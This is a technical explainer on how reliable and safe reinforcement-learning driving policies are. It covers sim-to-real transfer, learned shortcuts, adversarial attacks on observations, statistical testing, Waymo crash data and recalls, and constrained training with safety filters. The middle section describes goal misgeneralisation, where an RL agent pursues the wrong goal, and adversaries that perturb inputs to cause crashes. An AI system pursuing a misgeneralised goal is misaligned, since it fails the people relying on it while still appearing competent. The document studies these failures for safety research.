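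The objective is also an average, so failures in rare conditions may barely change it. If wet roads make up one in a thousand training episodes and the policy hits the van on every one of them, the 100-point penalty lowers its average return by only 0.1 points. Any precaution that lowers the return on dry roads by more than that reduces the average overall, even if it prevents every one of these crashes. An engineer can make wet roads more common in training or optimise for the worst setting in the range, but then the policy becomes more cautious everywhere.

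Automatic domain randomisation, one of the methods in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), starts training with easy conditions and widens the ranges as the policy improves, so engineers don't have to tune them by hand. According to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), policies trained with a fixed distribution tend to do worse in the target setting than policies trained adaptively.

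System identification takes the opposite approach and measures the real vehicle. Engineers record its motion and look for the simulator settings that reproduce the recording best:

$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi}\ \sum_t \big\lVert s^{\text{real}}_{t+1} - f_{\xi}(s^{\text{real}}_t, a_t) \big\rVert^2$$

where *f* is the simulator's prediction of the next state. The policy then trains with these settings. This only works if the simulator contains the right equations and only the numbers in them are wrong. If it has no term for brake delay, no setting can reproduce one.

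The recording must also contain enough information to distinguish between possible parameter values. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds needs 18.9 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A car that brakes at 5.1 m/s² without any delay needs the same distance, so stopping distances at that speed alone cannot distinguish the two. At 30 km/h the first car needs 7.5 metres and the second 6.8, so testing at both speeds distinguishes them. The method for legged robots mentioned above automates the choice of tests by searching for movement commands whose outcomes reveal the most about the unknown physical parameters.

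Measuring the target system's parameters, when possible, often works better than randomising them in simulation. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) compared the two approaches when each trial on the target system uses part of a fixed budget. In a case where the data could identify the parameters, a few trials closed most of the gap between simulation and the target system. Training at the estimated values then performed better than randomising around them.

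*Sim2Signal* (2026) provides similar evidence, although it concerns reinforcement learning for traffic lights. It introduced controlled differences in what the agent observes, what its actions do, how traffic evolves and how the system computes the reward, and tested 18 remedies in 33 settings. All four kinds of difference lowered the performance of a policy used without a remedy. The best remedies generally estimated what had changed instead of making the policy insensitive to it. Except for differences in the actions, however, a remedy that helped in one setting could fail in another, and the size of the loss did not predict which remedy would work.

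Neither result shows that measurement would solve the problem of human drivers. An engineer can measure a brake delay in an afternoon, but can't use a short series of trials to find simulator settings that represent everyone who might cross the road.

Fine-tuning continues training with data from the real vehicle. It doesn't need a correct model of the brakes or camera, because the real ones supply the data. But the car must be able to collect experience safely, engineers must be able to measure the reward outside the simulator, and the new data must cover the situations that matter. On the 250-metre private road, a safety driver made this possible. In traffic, most of the data would come from uneventful driving, and training on it could weaken emergency responses that the policy had learned in simulation.

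A less risky option is to fine-tune in a more realistic simulator. The thesis *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* first trains policies in SUMO, a simple traffic simulator, and then in one with detailed vehicle dynamics. It reports faster learning and better safety, but the second simulator can also be inaccurate.

Engineers can also make simulated camera images look more like real ones before training on them, which is one form of domain adaptation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists perception as the only part of the gap that this can reduce, whereas randomisation can in principle help with any part. A simulated pedestrian that looks real may still step off the kerb in an unrealistic way.

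### Learned shortcuts

A policy can perform perfectly in training by relying on a cue that happens to correlate with the right action there. If that correlation doesn't hold on the road, the policy fails, even if the simulator's physics are exact.

Causal confusion occurs when a network that copies an expert bases its actions on a sign of the expert's decision rather than the reason for it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of two networks trained on the same driver. One receives only a view of the road, while the other also receives a view of the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The second network predicts the recorded braking more accurately but drives worse. The light comes on only after the car has begun to brake, so a network that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking.

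Even with the light covered, past motion would reveal what the driver was doing. If a driver brakes twice a minute and the recording has ten decisions a second, the driver switches between braking and not braking four times in 600 decisions. A network that repeats the last action would be right 99.3% of the time but would never brake for the van. Giving the network several recent frames helps it infer speed, but also gives it the information it needs for this shortcut.

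Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) reported a related fault in a driving policy tested in the CARLA simulator, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their recordings often showed a stopped car staying stopped, for instance at a red light. The cloned policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and sometimes failed to start again after stopping.

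In goal misgeneralisation, the policy keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin elsewhere. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward throughout training, so training did not favour the first over the second. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

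The reward in this experiment was correct, unlike the misspecified rewards discussed earlier. A delivery car could fail in the same way if every address in its training towns were at the end of a street. On a real street, it might drive smoothly and obey every traffic rule, but pass the right house and stop at the last one. This example is hypothetical, and CoinRun is a simple game. The experiment shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in driving.

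Causal confusion and goal misgeneralisation both arise because two explanations fit the training data equally well. More data of the same kind cannot separate them, and neither can a test drawn from that data. A case in which the explanations lead to different behaviour helps, such as a level with the coin in the middle or a drive with a broken brake light.

The two errors differ in when they appear and what they look like. Causal confusion can show up as soon as the copy drives by itself, even on the roads where the expert drove, because the copy's own actions then produce the signs it relies on. Letting the copy drive and scoring the results can reveal the mistake. Reinforcement learning includes this step from the start, so the brake-light error is less likely, because an agent that never begins to brake keeps hitting the van. But the CoinRun agent also learned by reinforcement, practising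 in closed loop throughout, and its error appeared only when the environment changed. In a car, the same error would be harder to spot because the car would still drive competently. Looking for such shortcuts inside the network is a separate line of research.

### Disturbances chosen to cause a crash

Researchers test robustness by letting an adversary alter a policy's inputs within a fixed limit. Robust training, often called adversarial training, includes such an adversary during training so that the policy learns to drive despite the altered inputs.

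Fan and colleagues tested this on an unprotected left turn in SUMO, and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the same task. The policy receives numbers such as the distance and speed of the six nearest vehicles, and controls only acceleration. In both studies the adversary is rewarded only for collisions, because an adversary rewarded for lowering the policy's reward might just make the car slow. Both studies also train the policy to act similarly with and without the disturbance. Fan and colleagues' adversary can interfere at every step, while the one in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* can interfere at no more than five steps in an episode of up to 30. The table gives the share of turns completed without a collision.

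| Limit on the change to each input | PPO (Fan and colleagues) | Robust policy (Fan and colleagues) | PPO (Wei and colleagues) | Robust policy (Wei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 41% | 96% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.03 | 4% | 75% | 18% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 87% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.07 | not tested | not tested | 10% | 61% |

Robust training recovered most of the lost performance except at the largest disturbance, where more than a third of the turns still ended in a collision. Without any disturbance, the robust policies also drove more slowly than PPO, by about 15% for the policy of Wei and colleagues but only 4% for that of Fan and colleagues.

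The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The robust policy of Fan and colleagues did better at a limit of 0.05 than at 0.03, perhaps because the adversary was not equally effective at both. An earlier robust method that both papers use for comparison completed 98.5% of undisturbed turns in one paper and 81.7% in the other, although the manoeuvre, simulator and traffic density were the same. Such variation could explain differences of a few points between two robust methods, but it is far too small to explain the collapse of ordinary PPO.

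A policy can also be unsafe even if small changes to its observations change its actions only slightly. In the study by Fan and colleagues, one ordinary policy changed its actions less than the other comparison policies did when single observations were slightly altered. Against the adversary, at a limit of 0.05, that policy completed only 5% of its turns.

Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 86 studies of attacks on reinforcement learning and defences against them. They found that researchers had not tested most of the attacks on actual cars, and that only a few had considered whether the attacks were physically feasible. They list only two evaluations of defences for driving, one on a straight road and one at an intersection, neither on a real vehicle. That count is too low, since Fan and colleagues describe several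 other robust-training methods for driving. The lack of tests on real vehicles is the more serious gap, and the two left-turn studies do not fill it.

### Worst cases and ordinary risk

Researchers disagree about how relevant these attacks are to ordinary road risk. Demontis and colleagues point out that the attack studies often leave out conditions a real car faces, such as sensor noise, calibration errors, delays and weather, all of which could make an attack less effective. Only a minority of the attacks work without inside knowledge of the policy. Wei and colleagues add that constant interference is unrealistic, because danger in real driving is concentrated in a few critical moments.

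Random errors also do less damage than errors of the same size that an adversary chooses. Wei and colleagues' policy takes 26 numbers as input, and a random disturbance of them typically has only about 1/√26, or a fifth, of its size in the most harmful direction. Random errors also partly cancel over time. After 15 steps they add up to about √15, or four, times a single error, while 15 errors in the same direction add up to 15 times. If the policy's response is proportional to the disturbance, the adversary moves the car about 20 times as far as random errors do. Fan and colleagues found in their experiments that random noise caused only moderate changes in acceleration, which they considered more likely to make the ride unpleasant than to cause serious harm.

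The opposing argument is that natural disturbances and attacks expose the same weakness. The thesis on safety and security calls the boundary between the two porous, because both natural and deliberate disturbances can destabilise a learned policy. Real sensor errors are also often systematic. A camera mounted one degree off its intended angle misplaces every vehicle in the same direction at every step, so its errors don't cancel as random noise does.

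The success rates under attack are not estimates of crash rates on the road, because an adversary chooses when and in which direction to alter the observations, while the errors from a misaligned camera are not timed or aimed to cause a crash. Still, the PPO policy of Wei and colleagues completed every undisturbed turn but crashed in 82% of turns when the adversary could slightly alter at most five observations, so its perfect score did not reveal how small its safety margin was.

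A policy that scores well against one adversary may still fail against another that finds a disturbance the first one missed. Covering every disturbance within a limit requires a proof, which certified robustness aims to provide. To estimate the risk from ordinary sensor errors, engineers would need to record which errors real sensors make and how often, including errors that last a whole drive, and replay them to the policy. Deliberate attacks are a separate risk, and their frequency depends on who has a motive and access to the car or the road.

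## Measuring how reliable a learned policy is

Consistency across training runs helps a researcher choose a training method, but it does not measure how often the policy installed in a car fails, which is what matters to a passenger. If a method's runs vary in quality, a company can still discard the bad policies and install a good one. Another method may produce nearly the same policy every time, but that policy may hit a van once in every 10,000 approaches.

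### Luck in training

Training depends on chance in the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions, and the traffic that the simulator generates. A single number, the random seed, determines all of these in a program. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) measured how much the seed matters on simulated robots. They trained a two-legged running robot ten times with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. Although both groups used the same method, a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016, which most researchers would accept as proof that two methods differ. Henderson and colleagues show only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the experiment shows that five runs can mislead but doesn't measure how often this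 happens.

Software differences had effects just as large. Three public implementations of TRPO with the same network size scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running robot. A larger policy network cut PPO's score on a one-legged hopping robot from 2,790 to 61. A published PPO score is therefore a result for one implementation with one group of settings.

All the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out, and so did their own. A textbook formula gives an idea of what a comparison needs. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, and the true difference between two methods is Δ, then an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about

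$$n = 16\,\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\Big)^2$$

runs of each method. A difference as large as the spread between runs takes 16 runs of each, and one half as large takes 64. With five runs of each, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about twice the spread.

Few groups can do 64 training runs, so most need a way to report results from a handful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), the best-known source of advice on this, recommends giving a confidence interval with every score. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that would include the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. A common procedure, the bootstrap, draws thousands of new samples from the available runs, with repetition, and records how much their average varies. Henderson and colleagues had already computed such intervals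 for the running robot. PPO averaged 3,043 with an interval from 1,920 to 4,165, and a rival algorithm averaged 3,888 with an interval from 2,288 to 5,131, so those runs do not establish which algorithm is better.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so one freak run has little influence. This helps in comparing algorithms, but it can hide the failures a safety engineer is looking for. Suppose eight runs of the same method produce six policies that stop for the van and score 67, and two that hit it and score −30. The ordinary mean is about 43, but the interquartile mean is 67, the same as if every run had succeeded. Conditional value at risk, the usual measure of tail risk, averages only the worst share of outcomes. For the worst quarter of these runs, it is −30.

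Recent driving papers follow this advice only in part. Beerwerth and colleagues (2026) reported an average over the middle half of their runs, but these were test drives with finished policies, not repeated training. Abouelazm and colleagues (2026) trained each method three times, and Huang and colleagues (2026) trained each transferred policy once. Three good policies in three runs are weak evidence that a method is reliable, since a method that produced a bad policy in 63% of runs would still produce three good ones in a row about one time in twenty. The computation required is a fair excuse for training so few times, since a single run can take 300 million steps. But a company that retrains its policy every month may get a better or worse one each time.

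### What a benchmark score leaves out

Most CARLA papers report a trained policy's success rate, collision rate or driving score. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes within the rules of the test, which differ between papers. The collision rate can be the share of episodes with a collision or the number of collisions per kilometre. These two measures can diverge, as they did in the transfer experiments of Huang and colleagues.

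In the original version of CARLA's public leaderboard, the driving score for *N* routes is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \prod_{j} p_j^{\,n_{ij}}$$

where *R* is the percentage of route *i* that the car completed and *n* counts its infractions of type *j*. The factor *p* is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

Suppose one policy completes ten routes but hits a pedestrian on one of them. It scores 50 on that route and 100 on the other nine, for an average of 95. Another policy never hits anything but stops 5% short of the end of every route, so it also averages 95. The two policies differ on the worst tenth of their routes, where the first scores 50 and the second scores 95.

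Because the factors multiply, a policy can also score higher by stopping early. A policy that hits another vehicle once per kilometre scores 0.6 if it finishes a ten-kilometre route, but 7.2 if it parks after two kilometres.

A tail measure can only describe failures that occurred during the test. A good policy may complete ten routes, or a thousand, without failing, even though its failure rate is not zero.

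### What a clean record proves

If a policy has λ collisions per kilometre on average, and collisions occur independently of each other, the probability of driving *n* kilometres without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

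After 100 km without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is 3 per 100 km, so the policy may still crash as often as once every 33 km. To show with the same confidence that it crashes less than once in 800,000 km, a team needs 2.4 million km without a collision. One collision raises the required distance to 3.8 million km, and two raise it to 5 million km.

A car that is safe enough can also fail the test. A policy that crashes on average once every 1.6 million km is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2.4 million km without a collision. If developers may start again after each failed attempt, they will eventually pass, even with a worse car. A policy that crashes on average once every 800,000 km has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, and about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

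The calculation assumes that each kilometre is an independent sample of the driving the car will later do. A hundred laps of the same kilometre, in the same weather and with no other traffic, are closer to one sample than to a hundred. A record of mixed driving can also provide little evidence about rare conditions. If 1% of the 2.4 million km were in rain, the team has 24,000 crash-free kilometres in rain, and the policy may still crash once every 8,000 km in those conditions.

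Estimating a collision rate from kilometres driven also assumes that the policy stays the same. A software update can change the rate, so kilometres driven before the update count for the new version only if somebody can argue that the update made nothing worse. This is difficult to argue for a neural network because retraining adjusts many weights at once. A policy that has learned to handle flooded roads may brake slightly differently for a van on a dry road. By contrast, an engineer who changes one rule in a conventional planner can often list the situations that the rule affects.

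### Searching for the rare crash

Most of those millions of kilometres are uneventful, so testers try to skip them. Suppose another car makes a dangerous cut-in on one approach in 10,000, and the policy crashes in a tenth of those cases. Its crash rate is then one in 100,000 approaches. An ordinary simulation needs about ten million approaches to produce 100 crashes, but if the simulator makes the other car cut in every time, 1,000 are enough. The tester then multiplies the observed crash rate by 1/10,000 to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

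This technique is called importance sampling. In general form,

$$P(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of a traffic situation *x* on real roads and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The estimate is correct on average if the test can still produce every situation in which the policy might crash. The simple test above breaks this condition, since it would miss a crash that happens without a cut-in, so in practice testers mix ordinary and dangerous traffic.

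Choosing *q* is hard when a dozen cars can each do many things over many seconds. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to choose it. The learned policy controls the surrounding traffic and decides when a car should make a hostile manoeuvre and which manoeuvre to make. Ordinary training fails because very few moments in normal traffic affect whether a crash happens. Feng and colleagues therefore remove the uncritical moments from the training data and join the critical ones together, which makes the data "dense". They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. They report that this estimated the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If the same speed-up applied to the 2.4 million km, between 24 and 2,400 km would be enough.

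The speed-up depends on *p*, the model of how people drive, which Feng and colleagues built from recorded traffic. Any error in *p* carries over to the estimated crash rate. If dangerous cut-ins happen once in 1,000 approaches but *p* puts them at once in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and more simulation only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. Recordings also contain few crashes and few reactions to automated cars, so the model is least certain in the situations that matter most to the test. Accelerated testing is very useful for comparing two versions of a policy in the same simulated traffic, but its estimate of the crash rate on real roads is only as accurate as the traffic model.

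### Counting crashes in a robotaxi fleet

Waymo's fleet is large enough for direct measurement. As with any robotaxi, the results describe the whole system and not its learned parts.

The most useful independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund. Its main difficulty was that federal rules until 2025 made companies report even a scrape in a car park, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers started with 977 separate incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, as well as two with no usable description. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. The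 answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

Those cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over 50 million miles (80 million km). Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, with freeways excluded for both. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Streetsblog reports the 68% figure correctly. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* gives "roughly 65 percent" and dates it to "last year", which matches neither the study's result nor its period.

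The judgement about police reports is subjective, but the study compares it with federal data, which mention police involvement for 68% of the incidents coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those coded "no". Counting every "maybe" as a crash also biases the comparison against Waymo. The total is therefore fairly reliable, but the results for individual crash types are less so. Waymo cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers, though the interval includes no difference. They collided with cyclists 19% more often, based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% fewer to almost four times as many. The 81% reduction in injury crashes is biased in Waymo's favour because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

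By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than a benchmark for human drivers predicts, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

The estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first and 47% below the second. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for unreported crashes, which raises a rate by about half, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Neither benchmark is plainly wrong. Waymo's reflects the higher crash rate per mile on dense city streets, but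 the simpler one is easier for an outsider to check.

Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in three areas, which its website shows as a 100% reduction. The zero-failure bound better indicates what each record proves.

| Area | Miles without a driver | Upper limit on serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
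| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the absence of such crashes shows a crash rate at least 70% below the benchmark. In Atlanta, it doesn't yet show that the cars are better than people, because human drivers would have had about two such crashes on average over the same distance, and none about 15% of the time.

Fatal crashes are even rarer. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in one about every 45 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 136 million miles without one to show that it does better. Waymo's total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so the fleet drove about 100 million miles in the next six months. At that pace, driving 136 million miles takes about eight months. Waymo changes its software more often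 than that, so the fleet's fatality rate is always an average over several versions.

Insurance claims are a partly separate check, since they don't depend on police reports. The same paper summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% against recent cars with modern driver assistance. The insurer Swiss Re did the comparison with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

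No such rates exist for the other companies, because they publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and covers every company that files reports. But a fleet that crashed ten times as often as another, with the same mix of crash types, would look identical in this comparison.

### Recalls and the failures that crash counts miss

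A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the violation doesn't show up in the crash rate, even though the rule exists because a child may step out. In late 2025 the Austin school district listed 19 such violations by Waymo cars, including one while a student was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo changed its software that November and then filed a recall, but that the district counted at least five violations after the change. A year later the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the remedy had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations in question came after Waymo had said the remedy was in place.

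Three problems led to further recalls in 2026:

- Flooded roads. In April an empty car slowed for deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit but did not stop. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports.
- Closed freeway lanes. A June recall of 3,871 vehicles followed at least 13 entries into construction zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). In October and November there were 11 more entries into closed lanes. Three of them came after Waymo had narrowed the cars' operating conditions to prevent this, as Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports from the filings. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country.
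- Police directing traffic. A car stopped correctly at an officer's signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the car drove on and collided with another vehicle. Its software had not kept the instruction in force while the officer was out of sight.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 later freeway entries, so a crash rate would not reveal them. Both human benchmarks also exclude freeways. The repeated failures are more worrying than the number of recalls, since a recall is also how a company corrects a fault across its whole fleet. Waymo believed it had dealt with the school bus and closed lane problems, but its cars repeated both. Testing whether a school bus fix works takes many encounters with school buses, and cars have few of these in ordinary driving.

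Fleet statistics cannot measure how reliable a learned policy is, because changes to maps or operating limits can lower the fleet's crash rate without any change to a neural network. For example, Waymo updated its maps and tightened its weather limits after the flood, and it took its cars off the freeway after the incidents there.

### Comparing the car with an attentive driver

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it does not by itself make a car "safe". A stricter test compares the car with what a sober driver who was watching the road would have done in the same emergency. This test can be run in simulation, so a company can repeat it for each software release without waiting for the miles to accumulate.

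Waymo (2022) described tests that use a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), which estimates when an attentive driver would react to a threat. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to reconstructions of real fatal collisions. The simulated Waymo car entered 16 conflicts and did better than the model in all of them. Across these conflicts, the car reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model reduced it by 84%.

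The company's newer model, the Reference Driver or ReD, also simulates the driver's response after noticing the threat. Waymo (2026) says the model updates its predictions of what other road users will do, and chooses between braking, swerving and a combination of the two. It can also slow down early to avoid a conflict, which models of last-second reactions leave out. The underlying theory treats driving as an effort to avoid surprise. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, a 2025 paper on the approach, compared such a model with findings on how people behave when a car ahead brakes, an oncoming car drifts across, or a car fails to yield at a junction.

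The fairness of the comparison depends on how accurately the model represents a human driver. If the simulated human reacts a quarter of a second too late, their car travels another 3.5 metres at 50 km/h, which can turn a near miss into a crash and make the automated car look better. Waymo helped to develop both the model and the car being tested, although it has released research code for ReD that academics can examine. Other drivers caused the emergencies in the reconstructed collisions, so the test measures how well the automated car responds to their mistakes. It doesn't cover the car's own mistakes, such as driving into a closed lane when an attentive person would probably have seen the cones.

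## Constraints during training and safety filters at run time

An engineer who doubts that a reward penalizes collisions correctly can take them out of the reward and limit them instead, either during training or at run time. During training, the algorithm can look for the best policy among those that collide rarely enough. At run time, a separate program can check each proposed action and replace the unsafe ones. A training limit usually holds only on average, while a run-time check covers every decision but depends on correct information about the car and the road.

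### A limit on the average number of collisions

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to the usual reward. At each step the agent receives a reward *r* and a cost *c*, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

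where *d* is the limit. The Lagrangian method replaces this problem with a single formula:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] - d\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, and training adjusts it along with the policy:

1. Drive with the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
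2. Improve the policy with λ held fixed, as if the reward were *r* − λ*c*.
3. Compare the average cost *J* with the limit, and replace λ with λ + η(*J* − *d*), or with zero if that is negative. The step size η sets how fast the price moves.
4. Repeat.

Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per trip, the collision penalty λ is 100 and its step size η is 500. If the policy crashes on 5% of trips, λ rises by 500 × 0.04 = 20. The penalty for a collision is now 120 points, so the next update favours more careful driving. When the crash rate falls below 1%, λ starts to fall again. At any moment the agent is maximising a reward with an ordinary collision penalty, but the designer has chosen a tolerable crash rate and the algorithm searches for the penalty that produces it.

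That example ignores discounting, which can weaken the limit. If an event 30 seconds away counts for only 5% of its value, as it did with CaRL's reward, a limit of 0.01 on the discounted cost would allow the policy to crash at that point on 20% of trips. A designer who wants to limit collisions per trip should leave the cost undiscounted.

Constrained policy optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead restricts each policy update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. Hu and colleagues describe it as more computationally demanding and sensitive to sampling errors. They attribute the violations that remain under such methods mainly to how rare collisions become late in training. If the limit is one collision in 10,000 trips and each round of training has 100 trips, a policy exactly at the limit crashes in about one of every 100 rounds. λ falls a little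 in each round without a crash, and a single crash raises it by 99 times that amount.

### What such a limit permits

Training that limits a policy to an average of 0.01 collisions per trip has worked as intended if the policy crashes once in 100 trips. It has also worked as intended if the policy crashes on every wet-road trip and never on dry roads, provided that wet roads make up 1% of trips.

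Stricter limits are possible. If *C* is the total undiscounted cost of a trip, a designer can choose among these:

| Limit on | Condition | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The average | E[*C*] ≤ *d* | Bad trips, if enough good ones offset them |
| The probability | P(*C* > *k*) ≤ δ | A share δ of trips with a cost above *k*, however large |
| Every trajectory | *C* ≤ *k* always | No exceptions within the assumed conditions |

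For a collision that ends the trip, *C* is either 0 or 1, so the average cost equals the probability of a crash. When costs vary in size, such as the seconds a car spends too close to the one in front, a limit on the average differs from a limit on the probability of a high cost. An average of two seconds per trip could mean two seconds on every trip, or 200 seconds on one trip in a hundred. Only the first pattern meets a rule that at most one trip in 1,000 may exceed ten seconds.

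A limit that must hold on every trajectory requires assumptions about what can happen. If another driver may do anything, including steering into a parked car, no policy can satisfy the limit.

These limits apply to the finished policy, but collisions also happen during training, because the Lagrangian method raises the penalty for them only after they occur. Hu and colleagues counted collisions during training on a long simulated route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway. In 2,000 attempts, the common soft actor-critic algorithm crashed about 556 times. Its Lagrangian version crashed about 454 times, which would be unacceptable for a real car.

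The trained policies also crashed often in tests:

| Method | Collisions, two signalled junctions in dense traffic | Collisions, long route |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 26% | 24% |
| With the Lagrangian method | 21% | 17% |
| Method of Hu and colleagues | 3% | 5% |

The Lagrangian method's improvement of five to seven percentage points is smaller than the reported spread in the results, around ten points. Hu and colleagues' method limits predicted risk instead of waiting for a collision. It learns a model of how nearby cars will respond to each other and counts the model's uncertainty as part of the risk. The predicted risk gives the agent a signal at every step, which probably explains much of the gain.

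It is hard to tell from the paper how much speed the safer policies gave up in these tests. Hu and colleagues combine success and speed in one driving score, but some of the published scores are higher than their formula allows. Soft actor-critic had a 74% success rate at the junctions, so it could score at most 0.79 unless its average speed exceeded the maximum, but its published score is 0.84.

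### Checking one action at a time

A safety filter sits between the policy and the controls. It predicts the consequences of each proposed action and either passes the action on or substitutes another. The motorway trial near Nashville used a simple one, the separate controller that lowered the commanded speed as the gap ahead shrank.

In a simple example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and can brake at 6 m/s². A safety filter permits an action only if the car could still stop before the obstacle by braking fully from the next step onwards.

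If the car holds its speed for one step, it travels 1.5 metres and then needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. Holding is therefore safe only if the gap is at least 20.25 metres. If the car accelerates at 3 m/s² for one step, it travels 1.515 metres, reaches 15.3 m/s and then needs about 19.5 metres to stop. Accelerating is therefore safe only if the gap is at least about 21.0 metres.

At a measured gap of 20.6 metres, the filter blocks accelerating but allows holding speed. One step later the gap is 19.1 metres, so the filter also blocks holding speed and brakes fully. The car stops 35 cm short of the obstacle. If these numbers describe the car correctly and it starts far enough away, the filter prevents the collision whatever action the policy outputs.

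If the sensor reads one metre too long, the true gap is 19.6 metres. The filter calculates correctly from the wrong distance and again allows the car to hold its speed. After that step, 18.1 metres remain, but the car needs 18.75 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 10 km/h. If it had braked immediately, it would have stopped 85 cm short.

If the engineer knows that the sensor's error never exceeds one metre, the filter can subtract a metre from every reading. It would then treat a reading of 20.6 metres as 19.6 metres and brake immediately.

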